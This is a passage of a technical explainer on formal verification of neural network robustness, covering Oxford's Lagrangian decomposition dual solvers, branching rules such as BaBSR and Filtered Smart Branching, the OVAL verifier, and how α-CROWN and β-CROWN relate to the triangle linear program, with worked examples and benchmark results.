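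The proof covers only ReLU networks, though the method extends to sigmoids. The upper edge of a sigmoid's convex hull is either a straight line between the ends of the curve or a tangent line followed by the curve. The point where the tangent meets the curve has no simple formula, but a solver can find it by binary search before the ascent begins. The inner minimisation then checks only a few points per unit. Both teams ran their experiments on ReLU networks, so neither tested the derivation for sigmoid and tanh networks, which had been the main subject of the 2018 experiments.

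### Climbing from CROWN's bound

The ascent can start from a better point than zero. Bunel and colleagues showed that one choice of ρ gives exactly Wong and Kolter's bound, and De Palma and colleagues extended this to every propagation method of the same kind, including CROWN. Finding this ρ takes one backward pass. The 2018 dual can start from the same bound if it uses the matching λ, so both duals have this advantage.

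The simpler of the two solvers is supergradient ascent. At the current ρ, it finds the minimisers for all the pieces, measures how far the two copies of each hidden input disagree, and updates

ρ ← ρ + α(zᴮ − zᴬ),

where α is the step size. In practice, the team used Adam, a standard variant of gradient ascent that adapts the step for each variable, and reduced the step size steadily during the run.

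In the example, CROWN's ρ = (−1, 0.75) puts the input at x = −1, so zᴬ = (−1, −0.5). Both units have tied corners in the table above. Suppose the solver picks (0, 0) for the first and (l, 0) for the second, which gives zᴮ = (0, −0.5). The copies differ by (1, 0). A step of 0.25 in that direction gives ρ = (−0.75, 0.75), where the bound is −0.15, the best possible value.

For the first unit, −ρ₁ is the slope of CROWN's lower line, so the step lowered that slope from 1 to 0.75, the value that the area rule had failed to give. The supergradient can lead to this value because zᴬ depends on the multipliers of both units through their shared input.

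But the step size and the corners were both lucky choices. If the solver had picked (u, u) for both units, the disagreement would have been (2, 2), and the same step of 0.25 would have lowered the bound to −1.4. A much shorter step in that direction would have raised it. A supergradient step isn't guaranteed to improve the bound, so the user has to tune the step sizes.

### The proximal solver

The other solver avoids most of this tuning. It adds a quadratic penalty for disagreement to the objective,

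c·aₖ + d + Σ ρₗ·(zᴮₗ − zᴬₗ) + Σ (1/2η)‖zᴮₗ − zᴬₗ‖²,

which is known as the augmented Lagrangian. The solver alternates between two operations. With ρ fixed, it adjusts the network variables to reduce this objective. It then updates ρ ← ρ + (zᴮ − zᴬ)/η. This looks like a supergradient step of size 1/η, but the quadratic penalty has already brought the copies closer together, so the disagreement is usually smaller and more informative. A larger η makes each round easier to solve but limits how far ρ can move.

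The penalty links neighbouring pieces again, so comparing corners no longer gives the minimum directly. Bunel and colleagues handle this with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a method from 1956:

1. Replace the objective with its linear approximation at the current point.
2. Minimise the approximation by comparing corners as before, with ρ + (zᴮ − zᴬ)/η in place of ρ.
3. Move part of the way from the current point towards the minimiser.

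The constraints are convex and both ends of this move satisfy them, so every point in between does too. Along this line, the objective is quadratic in one variable, and a formula gives the best distance to move. The solver does this one layer at a time, so each layer can use the latest values from its neighbours.

One round in the example starts from the same ρ = (−1, 0.75), the same x = −1 and the same corners as the successful supergradient step, with η = 2. The linear approximation has its optimum at x = 1, and the best move is one-eighth of the way there, to x = −0.75. For the second unit, the optimum is the corner (1.5, 1.5), and the best move is again one-eighth of the way, which takes the unit's input from −0.5 to −0.25. The linear layer's copy is now −0.75 + 0.5 = −0.25, so the two copies agree. The first unit stays at zero, where its copies differ by 0.75. The update therefore adds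 0.375 to ρ₁ and leaves ρ₂ unchanged, and the bound rises from −0.4 to −0.275.

The supergradient solver has to put the second unit at one of two corners, and its success depends on which one. The proximal solver mixes the two corners to find an input that fits the rest of the network.

The inner minimisation can be approximate. In the experiments, the solver made only two passes over the layers before each update of ρ. A poor inner solution can slow progress but cannot make the bound invalid, because the solver finishes by evaluating q at the final ρ. The user still has to choose η. The team also added momentum, which carries over part of each update to the next.

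### How tight were the bounds in practice?

Both papers also test the solvers outside branch and bound, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 units. The team trained it on images attacked with perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, then bounded its outputs for perturbations of up to 12. For each test image, every method bounded the difference between the correct label's score and each of the other nine scores.

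The researchers measured how far each method's bound fell short of the exact solution to the triangle program, which they computed with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package. This tests how well a method solves the relaxation, but it doesn't show how many images the method can certify. Both papers bound the margin from above, which could prove that a network is vulnerable but not that it is robust. The relaxation is the same in both directions, so the comparison of solvers is still informative.

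An iteration of the new dual takes longer than one of the 2018 dual, and a proximal iteration takes longer still. In the settings the team used for branch and bound, 100 proximal iterations took about as long as 160 supergradient iterations on the new dual or 260 on the 2018 dual. To make the comparison fair, the researchers chose the numbers of iterations so that the three solvers took the same average time, and they repeated the test with three time budgets. In the 2021 version, all three solvers started from CROWN. The ranking, from loosest to tightest, was:

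| Method | Computation | Tightness |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | A few operations on the last layer | Very loose throughout |
| Wong and Kolter | One backward pass | Looser than CROWN on average |
| CROWN | One backward pass | Best of the fast methods |
| 2018 dual | Supergradient ascent | Tighter than CROWN |
| Decomposition dual | Supergradient ascent, same time | Consistently tighter than the 2018 dual |
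| Decomposition dual | Proximal solver, same time | Tightest of the three iterative solvers on average |
| Gurobi | Exact linear program | Reference |

The comparison between the two supergradient solvers is the most useful because they ran on the same GPU with the same update rule and the same step sizes, which the researchers had found to be the best for both. The advantage can therefore be attributed to the choice of dual. The researchers also ran the 2018 method to the end and evaluated the new dual at its final μ. This tightened the bound for most images, so the theorem's inequality is usually strict in practice. Optimising the new dual from the start was still better in the vast majority of cases.

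Bunel and colleagues repeated the test on a network with ordinary training, using perturbations of up to 5 levels, and the gap between the duals was even wider. For some properties, the 2018 method still gave rather loose bounds after 1,040 iterations. The proximal solver again gave better bounds than supergradient ascent, but it took longer to run on this network, which weakens the case for it.

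Gurobi was far slower than the dual solvers, partly because it ran on four processor cores while they ran on a GPU. Bunel and colleagues concede that this comparison may seem unfair, but reply that being able to use a GPU is a large part of what their methods offer. They also tried stopping Gurobi once it had used as much time as 400 proximal iterations. This saved little time and made its bounds much worse, because each iteration of its algorithm, the dual simplex method, takes so long. The dual solvers avoid this problem because they are anytime methods with short iterations.

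These tests cover one network design, trained in two ways, and the researchers tuned the settings on a small subset of the same test images. The results support the ranking of the solvers for similar networks with a few thousand ReLUs. The theorem gives a reason to expect the two duals to rank in the same order on other networks, but no such theorem covers the proximal solver's lead over supergradient ascent.

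De Palma and colleagues put the running time of the dual solvers at about a thousand times that of CROWN. A few iterations were enough to improve the worst of CROWN's bounds, and more iterations gave significantly better average bounds. They concede that the extra running time might seem disproportionate, but justify it by the time that tighter bounds save inside branch and bound.

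## How did Oxford turn dual bounds into a complete verifier?

A tight bound saves time in branch and bound when it settles a subproblem that the verifier would otherwise split again. How much time it saves depends on the rest of the verifier, especially the branching rule. The Oxford group had been working on branching since 2018, two years before it published its own dual solver.

### Earlier verifiers as branch and bound

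The group's framework describes a verifier by three choices: which subproblem to process next, how to split it, and how to bound the resulting pieces. Bunel and colleagues identified which option existing verifiers used for each choice.

Reluplex looks least like branch and bound. It keeps a trial value for every variable in the network and repairs violated constraints one at a time, starting with the linear ones. One repair can break another constraint, so the process might never end. When the same ReLU needs repair too often, Reluplex splits it into its active and inactive cases. In the framework, the repairs are a search for a counterexample, which would give an upper bound below zero. If the linear constraints alone have no solution, the subproblem cannot contain a counterexample, and this serves as a positive lower bound.

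For an unstable ReLU, Reluplex uses the linear constraints a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u. Planet replaces a ≤ u with the sloping edge of the triangle. In the example network, Reluplex's constraints give a bound of −0.9, no better than interval arithmetic, while Planet's give −0.15. But Planet has no rule for choosing which ReLU to split, whereas Reluplex splits first the ones it has repaired most often. Two other verifiers, ReluVal, which splits the input region, and Neurify, which splits ReLUs, use gradients to help choose each split.

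The group then recombined the separate parts into new verifiers. One of these, BaBSB, splits the input region. To choose a split, it tries halving each input dimension, computes Wong and Kolter's fast bound on both halves, and picks the dimension whose worse half has the best bound. The group tested it on 188 properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs. BaBSB solved 98% of them within one hour, while Reluplex solved 79% within two. BaBSB spent about six times as long on each subproblem but needed far fewer of them. Some of its advantage may come from using Gurobi to solve its linear programs, since Reluplex used a free solver that is probably slower.

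Neither BaBSB nor reluBaB worked on image classifiers. BaBSB has to test every input dimension, and even a small MNIST image has 784. reluBaB split ReLUs and recomputed every intermediate bound with a linear program after each split. It solved none of the properties, even the easy ones, within 100 seconds. A verifier for these networks needed to split ReLUs and use little computation to choose which ones.

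### Scoring every ReLU in one pass

The ideal branching rule would try every possible split, bound both children each time, and keep the best split. Researchers in integer programming call this full strong branching. On a network with thousands of unstable ReLUs, this would mean computing thousands of bounds for a single decision, so Bunel and colleagues added a rough substitute to the 2020 version of their work. They called the resulting verifier BaBSR, where SR stands for "smart ReLU".

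The rule starts from Wong and Kolter's backward pass, which gives each hidden unit a multiplier λ. Let b be the unit's bias, let s = u/(u − l) be the slope of the triangle's top edge, and let K = −ul/(u − l) be the height at which that edge crosses zero. An unstable unit then contributes −sλb − K·max(λ, 0) to the bound. After a split, the contribution becomes −λb if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. The estimated changes in the bound are therefore

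- inactive child: sλb + K·max(λ, 0)
- active child: (s − 1)λb + K·max(λ, 0)

BaBSR's score is the absolute value of the smaller change, and the verifier splits the ReLU with the highest score. The estimate ignores how a real split would also alter the multipliers in earlier layers, so a single backward pass can score every ReLU in the network.

In the example, λ is (−1, 1) and the biases are 0 and 0.5. Both estimates for the first unit are zero. For the second unit, they are 0.75 and 0.25, so its score is 0.25 and BaBSR splits it.

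On an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, BaBSR solved more properties than Gurobi did with a mixed-integer program. On a smaller version of the network, BaBSR did better on the easier properties but slightly worse on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspected that the estimates become unreliable after many splits. BaBSR also did badly on artificial networks in which the units of a layer were highly correlated. Fixing one unit in such a network changes the possible inputs of many others, but the score is calculated as if everything else stays the same.

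### Learning to branch

Lu and Kumar (2019), also at Oxford, trained a second network to imitate strong branching in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*. It is a graph neural network, which takes a set of connected nodes as input. The nodes are the units of the network being verified, and the edges carry that network's weights. Each node starts with information such as the unit's intermediate bounds, its bias, and its values in the current linear program. The model passes information forward and then backward through the layers several times, then scores every unstable ReLU.

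The training signal measures how much of the remaining gap a split closes. If the parent's bound is p < 0 and the children's bounds are p₁ and p₂, the measure is

m = (min(p₁, 0) + min(p₂, 0) − 2p) / (−2p).

A value of 1 means that the split proves both children, and 0 means that it achieves nothing. With the triangle linear program and the root's intermediate bounds, the first ReLU in the example has a value of 0 and the second has a value of 1.

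Computing m for every possible split would have taken too long, even for training. Lu and Kumar therefore ran strong branching only on the ReLUs that BaBSR rated highly and a random sample from each layer. They grouped splits of similar quality into classes and trained the model to rank the classes, so it did not have to learn to distinguish splits that were almost equally good.

A bad choice can waste a lot of computation, because the children of a badly split subproblem look much like their parent and the model is likely to choose badly again. If a split improves the bound by less than a set threshold, the verifier switches to a hand-written rule that takes little compute. It can also use such failures to adjust the model during the run.

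On 773 CIFAR-10 properties of medium difficulty, the learned rule cut the average number of branches from 1,405 to 583 and the average time from 1,370 to 592 seconds. On 426 harder properties, timeouts fell from 41% to 22%. The rule was trained only on the smallest of three networks, but it also cut branches by about half on the two larger ones. However, generating the training examples takes a lot of computation, and Lu and Kumar expected the rule to transfer only if the data and the bounding method stay the same.

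### Filtered Smart Branching

A fast dual bound makes it possible to test a few splits directly, without any training. De Palma and colleagues used this in Filtered Smart Branching, or FSB, the branching rule of BaDNB. It works in four steps:

1. Run the backward pass once and give each unstable ReLU two scores. The first is a modified version of BaBSR's score. The second is K·max(λ, 0), which BaBSR kept as a backup for cases where its main score was too small to be useful.
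2. In each layer, keep the ReLU with the highest first score and the one with the highest second score.
3. For each ReLU that remains, create both children and bound them with CROWN and with Wong and Kolter's method, keeping the tighter result.
4. Split the ReLU whose worse child has the highest bound.

The filter makes the test computationally practical. In the largest network of the OVAL benchmark, described below, it reduces up to 6,756 ReLUs in five layers to at most ten candidates, so step 3 computes bounds for at most 20 children.

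BaBSR's score uses the smaller of the two estimated changes and FSB's first score uses the larger, so the second unit in the example scores 0.25 under the old rule and 0.75 under the new one. De Palma and colleagues say that they made this change to favour splits that help both children, but step 4 of FSB does that instead. Judging by the formulas, the new score may often work better because the larger estimate is never negative. The smaller estimate can be negative, and BaBSR's absolute value then turns a large predicted loss into a high score.

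In the example, the second unit has the higher value on both scores, so it would be the only candidate. Suppose that both units reach the test anyway. With intermediate bounds from the root, the children have these bounds:

| ReLU split | Child | CROWN | Wong and Kolter | Tighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Active | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| First | Inactive | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Second | Active | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
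| Second | Inactive | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The worse child has a bound of −0.9 if the first ReLU is split and 0.1 if the second is split, so FSB splits the second. Both children then have positive bounds, which completes the proof. Either fast method alone would have left one child open.

The bounds for the first ReLU are looser than necessary because both fast methods let x range from −1 to 1 even when that unit is active and x cannot be negative. A dual solver accounts for the split constraint and raises both children's bounds to −0.15, the limit set by the root's intermediate bounds. The fast test estimates the bounds poorly here but still ranks the two splits correctly.

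FSB looks only one split ahead. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat it as the simplest case of a more general method that tries sequences of splits. They added a two-split version to α,β-CROWN and used it for the first five rounds of branching before returning to FSB. This reduced the average solving time by 8% to 22%, depending on the network, for true properties of six image classifiers that needed branch and bound, but it solved only two more of them. One step of lookahead seems to capture most of the benefit in that tool. Davis and colleagues call FSB the standard rule in recent work, but the 2021 De Palma paper they cite for it is a different one, about tighter relaxations.

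### The rest of BaDNB

BaDNB picks a batch of 100 to 1,600 subproblems, depending on the experiment, taking those with the lowest bounds. It chooses a split for each and bounds all the children together on a GPU. The dual solver already handles many units in parallel, and batching extends this parallelism to subproblems.

Each child subproblem starts with its parent's multipliers. A split changes only one hidden unit, so these multipliers are usually a good starting point. They also guarantee that the child's initial bound is at least as high as its parent's, because with the same multipliers, the child's inner minimum is taken over a subset of the parent's values.

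In the example, the parent's best multipliers are ρ = (−0.75, 0.75), which give a bound of −0.15. Both children start at −0.15, whichever ReLU the verifier splits. After a split on the second ReLU, further ascent can raise their bounds to 0.1 and 0.6. After a split on the first, −0.15 is already the best possible value. Fast propagation starts afresh for each child, so a child's bound can be worse than its parent's. Both fast methods give the parent a bound of −0.4, but a split on the first ReLU leaves one child at −0.9.

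BaDNB computes intermediate bounds only once, for the original problem. A split can tighten the bounds of every unit in later layers, and BaBSR recomputed them each time, which can mean thousands of extra bounds per subproblem on a medium-sized convolutional network. De Palma and colleagues instead computed better bounds at the root, taking the tighter of CROWN's and Wong and Kolter's for each layer, and reused them throughout the search. Reused bounds can be looser than recomputed ones. In the example, a split on the first ReLU proves the property only if the verifier recomputes the bounds. BaDNB compensates for the weaker bounds by processing more subproblems in the same time.

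BaDNB can increase the number of dual iterations during the search. Splits deep in the tree tend to improve the bound less than early ones, so at some point spending more time on each bound is better. BaDNB keeps a running average of how much the bound rises from parent to child. On one early subproblem, it measures how much the next larger number of iterations would raise the bound, then scales this gain down to account for the extra time. When the scaled gain exceeds the running average, BaDNB switches to the larger number.

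The verifier looks for counterexamples by running the network on the last input that the dual solver produced. This input is usually not optimal for the relaxation, because the solver stops early.

### Which parts made the difference?

De Palma and colleagues tested these choices one at a time on a set of problems they named OVAL, after the group. OVAL is a subset of the CIFAR-10 properties that Lu and Kumar had made for their branching experiments. It covers three convolutional networks, Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (6,756), all trained with Wong and Kolter's method. Each network has 100 properties, each pairing an image with one wrong label and a perturbation size. Every verifier had one hour per property, and a timeout counted as a full hour in the averages.

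The first test kept BaBSR's branching rule and changed only the method for bounding the output. The table gives average times, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 dual, supergradient ascent | 813 s (20%) | 639 s (13%) | 257 s (4%) |
| Decomposition dual, supergradient ascent | 776 s (19%) | 562 s (12%) | 229 s (3%) |
| Decomposition dual, proximal solver | 809 s (20%) | 499 s (10%) | 207 s (3%) |
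| Triangle linear program, Gurobi | 1,352 s (25%) | 1,237 s (17%) | 783 s (7%) |
| Fast propagation | 2,418 s (66%) | 3,043 s (84%) | 2,055 s (53%) |

Fast propagation did worst by a wide margin, even though it processed the most subproblems, about 726,000 per property on Base. It took only about two minutes on average for the Base properties it solved, so its poor result came from the large share it never finished. Gurobi computed exact bounds and needed only about 7,000 subproblems on Base, compared with 166,000 for the proximal solver, but each one took far longer. As in the earlier tests, Gurobi ran on processor cores while the dual solvers had a GPU.

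The gain from Lagrangian decomposition itself was modest. On Base, replacing Gurobi with DeepMind's 2018 dual saved 539 seconds, and switching to the better of the two new solvers saved another 37. The proximal solver cut the 2018 dual's time by about a fifth on the two larger networks, but hardly at all on Base. The 2018 dual therefore provided most of the improvement over Gurobi, once Oxford had put it on a GPU and given it good starting multipliers.

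For the second test, the team kept the proximal solver and changed the branching rule.

| Branching rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR's rule | 823 s (20%) | 524 s (11%) | 234 s (4%) |
| The same rule with FSB's first score | 704 s (17%) | 300 s (6%) | 256 s (4%) |
| Graph neural network | 634 s (14%) | 275 s (6%) | 88 s (1%) |
| FSB | 546 s (12%) | 247 s (6%) | 32 s (0%) |

The new score alone helped on Base and Wide. On Deep, it tended to split earlier layers, so the verifier had to recompute more intermediate bounds and became slower. Adding the direct test of candidates fixed this, and the average number of subproblems on Deep fell from about 15,400 with BaBSR's rule to 1,700 with FSB. FSB, which needs no training, also beat the graph network on all three networks. De Palma and colleagues had retrained the graph network for their solver but left out its adjustment during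 the run, which had slightly improved results in Lu and Kumar's tests.

Further tests covered the remaining choices. The next table puts the average times in order, from the older verifier to the finished one. (The branching test computed an additional bound for each subproblem, so its times for FSB differ slightly from these.)

| Configuration | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1,352 s | 1,237 s | 783 s |
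| Proximal solver replaces Gurobi | 809 s | 499 s | 207 s |
| FSB replaces BaBSR's branching rule | 527 s | 246 s | 31 s |
| CROWN improves the intermediate bounds | 385 s | 248 s | 18 s |
| Intermediate bounds only at the root | 329 s | 230 s | 11 s |
| Adaptive iterations (complete BaDNB) | 309 s | 166 s | 10.5 s |

On Base, computing intermediate bounds only at the root raised the average number of subproblems from about 57,000 to 97,000 but still saved time. Adapting the number of iterations mattered mainly on Wide. On Deep, the proximal solver and FSB each improved performance substantially, with FSB giving the larger proportional gain. Overall, BaDNB was about 4 times as fast as the Gurobi version of BaBSR on Base, 7 times on Wide and 75 times on Deep.

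These averages depend heavily on timeouts. BaDNB timed out on seven of the Base properties, and these one-hour timeouts account for 252 seconds of its 309-second average. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, averaged 806 seconds but timed out on only five. Its results came from the field's 2020 competition, where it ran on 14 processor cores.

The benchmark is also biased, because Lu and Kumar had used BaBSR to set the perturbation sizes so that each property would be neither too easy nor too hard for it. They also avoided sizes at which BaBSR found a counterexample. The benchmark therefore mostly tests how well a verifier proves properties, and the speed-ups over BaBSR may not carry over to properties chosen another way.

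A second experiment partly addresses this concern. De Palma and colleagues tested two larger CIFAR-10 networks, with 16,643 and 49,411 ReLUs, using the same perturbation size for every image. BaDNB timed out on 5% of the properties for the smaller network and 14% for the larger one, compared with 22% and 34% for BaBSR with the proximal solver. FSB and the other changes therefore also helped on properties that had not been chosen using BaBSR.

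### The released verifier

The group released its code as the OVAL verifier, which has the same name as the benchmark. The verifier accepts networks in ONNX, a common file format, but only if they alternate linear layers and ReLUs. It includes scripts for the 2021 competition. It searches for counterexamples with an adversarial attack instead of using the inputs left over from the dual solver.

OVAL's documentation lists many of the methods described so far: interval arithmetic, Wong and Kolter's method, CROWN, DeepMind's 2018 dual, the decomposition solvers and the Gurobi linear program. It also lists solvers for a relaxation tighter than the triangle relaxation. In one run, users can combine bounding methods that need different amounts of computation. For branching, they can choose input splitting, BaBSR's rule or FSB. OVAL does not include the graph neural network, whose code is available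 separately.

The list also includes β-CROWN, which the documentation credits to Wang and colleagues and calls a state-of-the-art solver for the triangle relaxation. The Oxford group had therefore added the American group's bounding method to its verifier, alongside its own dual solvers for the same relaxation.

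## How does β-CROWN work, and what did it take from earlier dual work?

β-CROWN, the bounding method that Oxford later added to the OVAL verifier, grew out of bound propagation. The original CROWN of 2018 chose the slope of each lower line by a fixed rule. Over the next three years, the CROWN group automated the calculation for other kinds of network, replaced the fixed rule with optimisation, and finally made the backward pass take account of split constraints. With that last change, the group's method was solving the same linear program as Oxford's dual solvers.

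### Optimising the slopes

In 2020, Kaidi Xu, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues built auto_LiRPA, a software library for bound propagation. LiRPA stands for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis", the group's name for the family of methods that includes CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's bound. The library derives the backward pass automatically, even for networks such as Transformers that are more complicated than a plain stack of layers. It runs on a GPU and can differentiate a bound with respect to the numbers used to compute it.

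Later that year, several of the same researchers published *Fast and Complete*, which used those derivatives to improve CROWN's lower lines. Researchers now usually write the slope of a lower line, called s in the CROWN example above, as α. The method starts from slopes chosen by a fast rule, computes the bound, and moves every α in the direction that raises the bound. If a slope goes below 0 or above 1, the method sets it back to that limit. The group later called this α-CROWN.

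In the example network, f(x) = 0.6 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5), propagation gives a bound of −0.15 − |α − 0.75|. At CROWN's choice of α = 1, the bound is −0.4 and its derivative with respect to α is −1, so the ascent lowers α and reaches the best bound, −0.15, at α = 0.75.

The best slopes also give the optimum of the triangle linear program if the intermediate bounds are the same, because Salman and colleagues had shown that the slopes correspond to dual variables of that program. DeepMind objected in 2018 that Wong and Kolter's formulation makes the dual problem non-convex. That objection is now somewhat justified, because gradient ascent may not find the best slopes, as *Fast and Complete* acknowledges. But any slopes in the permitted range give a valid bound, so poor slopes only make the bound looser.

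### How propagation can beat the linear program

A linear programming solver has to treat the intermediate bounds as fixed numbers, because the problem would be non-linear if they were variables. Bound propagation computes them with the same backward pass as the final bound, so they also depend on the slopes in earlier layers. Gradient ascent on the final bound can therefore tighten the intermediate bounds too, which shrinks the triangle relaxations in later layers.

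Both hidden units in the example are in the first layer, where the intermediate bounds are already exact. To see the effect, we can feed the network's output into another ReLU and try to prove that

F(x) = 0.9 − ReLU(f(x))

is positive. This is true, since f never exceeds 0.6. CROWN's fixed slopes put the new ReLU's input between −0.4 and 1.1, while optimised slopes narrow this to between −0.15 and 0.85.

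| Method | Bounds on the new ReLU's input | Lower bound on F |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program with CROWN's intermediate bounds | −0.4 to 1.1 | −0.017 |
| Propagation with all slopes optimised | −0.15 to 0.85 | 0.05 |

The linear program finds the exact optimum of a looser relaxation and fails to prove the property, while propagation with optimised slopes proves it. With the narrower bounds, the linear program would also reach 0.05.

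Wang and colleagues later measured the effect on real classifiers. For an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, the linear program with CROWN's intermediate bounds verified 3.5% of 200 test images and took 22 seconds per image. Propagation with optimised slopes verified 14.0% in 2.7 seconds per image. The linear program with the optimised intermediate bounds also verified 14.0%, but took 40 seconds per image. On six CIFAR-10 networks, optimised propagation verified at most one percentage point more than the linear program with CROWN's bounds, but was much faster, taking 1.6 to 5.5 seconds per image instead of 2 to 26 minutes.

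### What propagation ignores after a split

*Fast and Complete* used the optimised bounds inside branch and bound, with a parallel version of BaBSR's branching rule and batches of 200 to 400 subproblems on a GPU. When this verifier splits a ReLU, it treats the unit as linear but doesn't enforce the condition on the unit's input that makes it linear.

This weakness loosened the fast bounds in the FSB example above, where the active child of a split on the first ReLU kept a bound of −0.4. Optimising the slopes does not improve that bound, because propagation bounds f in that child by −0.15 + 0.25x, which contains no α. The α terms are absent because the first ReLU is now linear and the second uses the fixed upper edge of its triangle.

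Bounds can stay loose even after every unstable ReLU has been split. The network is linear in each of the resulting subproblems, called leaves, but propagation still minimises it over the whole input region, including points that violate the splits. *Fast and Complete* uses the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), whose output is always zero, to prove that such a verifier is incomplete. Two of the network's four leaves require x to be negative and non-negative at once. Propagation gives both of these impossible leaves a lower bound of −1, and no ReLUs remain to split to tighten it.

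The team addressed this by calling a linear programming solver when the list of open subproblems reached 12,000. The solver enforces split constraints, so it can prove a subproblem or show that no input satisfies that subproblem's constraints. If it succeeds, the verifier tries the parent subproblem next, since settling the parent removes all of its descendants.

According to a second theorem in the paper, the verifier is complete if a linear program detects every impossible leaf. The example network suggests that this condition is too weak. When the first ReLU is inactive and the second is active, x can lie anywhere from −0.5 up to 0, so the leaf is possible. There f equals 0.1 − x and stays above 0.1, but propagation minimises 0.1 − x over the whole region and gets −0.9. The verifier avoids this problem because it also uses the linear program to compute a bound.

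Despite this weakness, the verifier performed well. On the easiest properties for the Base network in Lu and Kumar's full collection, BaBSR with a linear programming solver took 522 seconds on average. The new verifier took 587 seconds with batching but unoptimised slopes, 94 with optimised slopes but no batching, and 12 with both. The team also ran Oxford's Lagrangian decomposition solver with BaBSR's branching rule on the same machine. On the hardest Base properties, the new verifier took 634 seconds and Oxford's took 628. On the Deep network, the times were 82 and 230 seconds respectively.

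### Adding the β term

β-CROWN makes each split constraint part of the objective, with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the notation used above for the 2018 dual, suppose that the backward pass has reached layer l and has bounded f from below by a linear function of the hidden outputs aₗ₊₁, with coefficients vₗ₊₁. The next step has three parts:

1. Replace each ReLU with a line, as in CROWN. The coefficients on the inputs zₗ are then Dₗvₗ₊₁, where the diagonal matrix Dₗ contains the slopes. A slope is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. For an unstable unit, it is α if the coefficient is positive and u/(u − l) if it is negative.
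2. For each unit that branching has split, add −βz if the split constraint is z ≥ 0, or +βz if it is z < 0.
3. Substitute zₗ = Wₗaₗ + bₗ to obtain a linear function of the previous layer's outputs.

The coefficients for the previous layer are therefore

vₗ = Wₗᵀ(Dₗvₗ₊₁ + Sₗβₗ),

where the diagonal matrix Sₗ has −1 for a unit split as active, +1 for a unit split as inactive, and 0 for the rest. Setting every β to zero gives CROWN again. Wang and colleagues point out that someone with a working version of CROWN needs to add only this one term after each ReLU layer.

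By weak duality, the result is a valid lower bound for any β ≥ 0, because the added term is never positive at an input that satisfies the split constraint.

For the active child above, the bound becomes −0.15 + (0.25 − β)x. At β = 0, the minimiser is x = −1, which violates the constraint by 1, so the ascent raises β. At β = 0.25, x drops out and the bound is −0.15. For the inactive child, the bound is −0.15 + (β − 0.75)x, and raising β from 0 to 0.75 improves it from −0.9 to −0.15. These are the bounds that a dual solver would give.

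### The theorem and the four leaves

Carried back to the input, the calculation gives the main theorem of Wang and colleagues. For all inputs in C that satisfy the split constraints,

min f(x) ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of min over x in C of [(g + Pβ)·x + q·β + r].

Here g and r are the coefficients and the constant that the pass would produce with every β at zero. The matrix P and the vector q give the effect of each β on the coefficients and the constant once the pass reaches the input. When the input region is a box, a simple formula gives the inner minimum, so the method searches only over β and the slopes. In the experiments, it ran 20 steps of Adam for each subproblem.

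With both ReLUs split, the example has four leaves:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | f on the leaf | Inputs allowed | Bound without β | Bound with β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Active | Inactive | 0.6 + x | None | −0.4 | Infeasible |
| Inactive | Active | 0.1 − x | −0.5 to 0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0.6 | −1 to −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

On the third leaf, the function to minimise is (−1 + β₁ − β₂)x + 0.1 − 0.5β₂. Setting β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0 cancels the x term and leaves 0.1, the best possible bound.

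The second leaf requires both x ≥ 0 and x < −0.5. Its function is (1 − β₁ + β₂)x + 0.6 + 0.5β₂. Setting β₁ = 1 + β₂ removes x and leaves a bound of 0.6 + 0.5β₂, which grows without limit as β₂ increases. By duality, an unbounded dual means that no input satisfies the constraints. The verifier discards a subproblem as soon as its bound turns positive, so β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0 are enough here, since they give a bound of 0.6.

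### Equality with the linear program

Wang and colleagues also derived the bound from the triangle linear program with split constraints. They gave every constraint a multiplier and constructed the dual as Wong and Kolter had. An unstable ReLU has one multiplier for a ≥ 0 and another for a ≥ z, and its α is the second divided by the sum of the two. The βs are the multipliers for the split constraints. The dual simplifies to the same backward pass as before, so with fixed intermediate bounds, the best α and β give exactly the optimum of the split-constrained linear program.

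Oxford's decomposition solver has the same limit, but it has no separate multiplier for a split. It keeps each ReLU as a constraint inside its own piece of the network, so a split only narrows the range of values the unit can take there. The multiplier ρ, which already links the two copies of the unit's input, can take any real value and adjusts to the new range. In CROWN, the slopes determine ρ, so when a split fixes a unit's slope at 0 or 1, the unit has no free variable left until β adds one.

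Setting ρₗ = −(Dₗvₗ₊₁ + Sₗβₗ) in Oxford's dual gives exactly the β-CROWN bound. On the third leaf, for example, the best β corresponds to ρ = (−1, 1). The constant terms are 0.6 − 0.5, and the input term and both units contribute zero, so the bound is 0.1. With fixed intermediate bounds, β-CROWN can therefore be seen as a search over some of the points in Oxford's dual, always including a best one.

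### Joint optimisation and completeness

β-CROWN can also optimise the intermediate bounds, as α-CROWN does, and include the effect of splits in earlier layers. Each bound on each hidden unit is then a separate problem with its own α and β variables. For L layers of d units, this makes on the order of L²d² variables. Wang and colleagues reduced this to the order of L²d by sharing variables among the units of a layer. *Fast and Complete* had used a single set of slopes for everything, on the order of Ld.

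In the main experiments, the team found it too slow to recompute the intermediate bounds for every subproblem, so they optimised them once, for the original problem, and later updated only the bounds of the units they split. The original problem has no splits, so only the slopes contributed. Even so, the optimisation cut the average time from 140 to 118 seconds on Base and from 91 to 78 on Wide. On Deep, which is easy to verify, it increased the time from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds.

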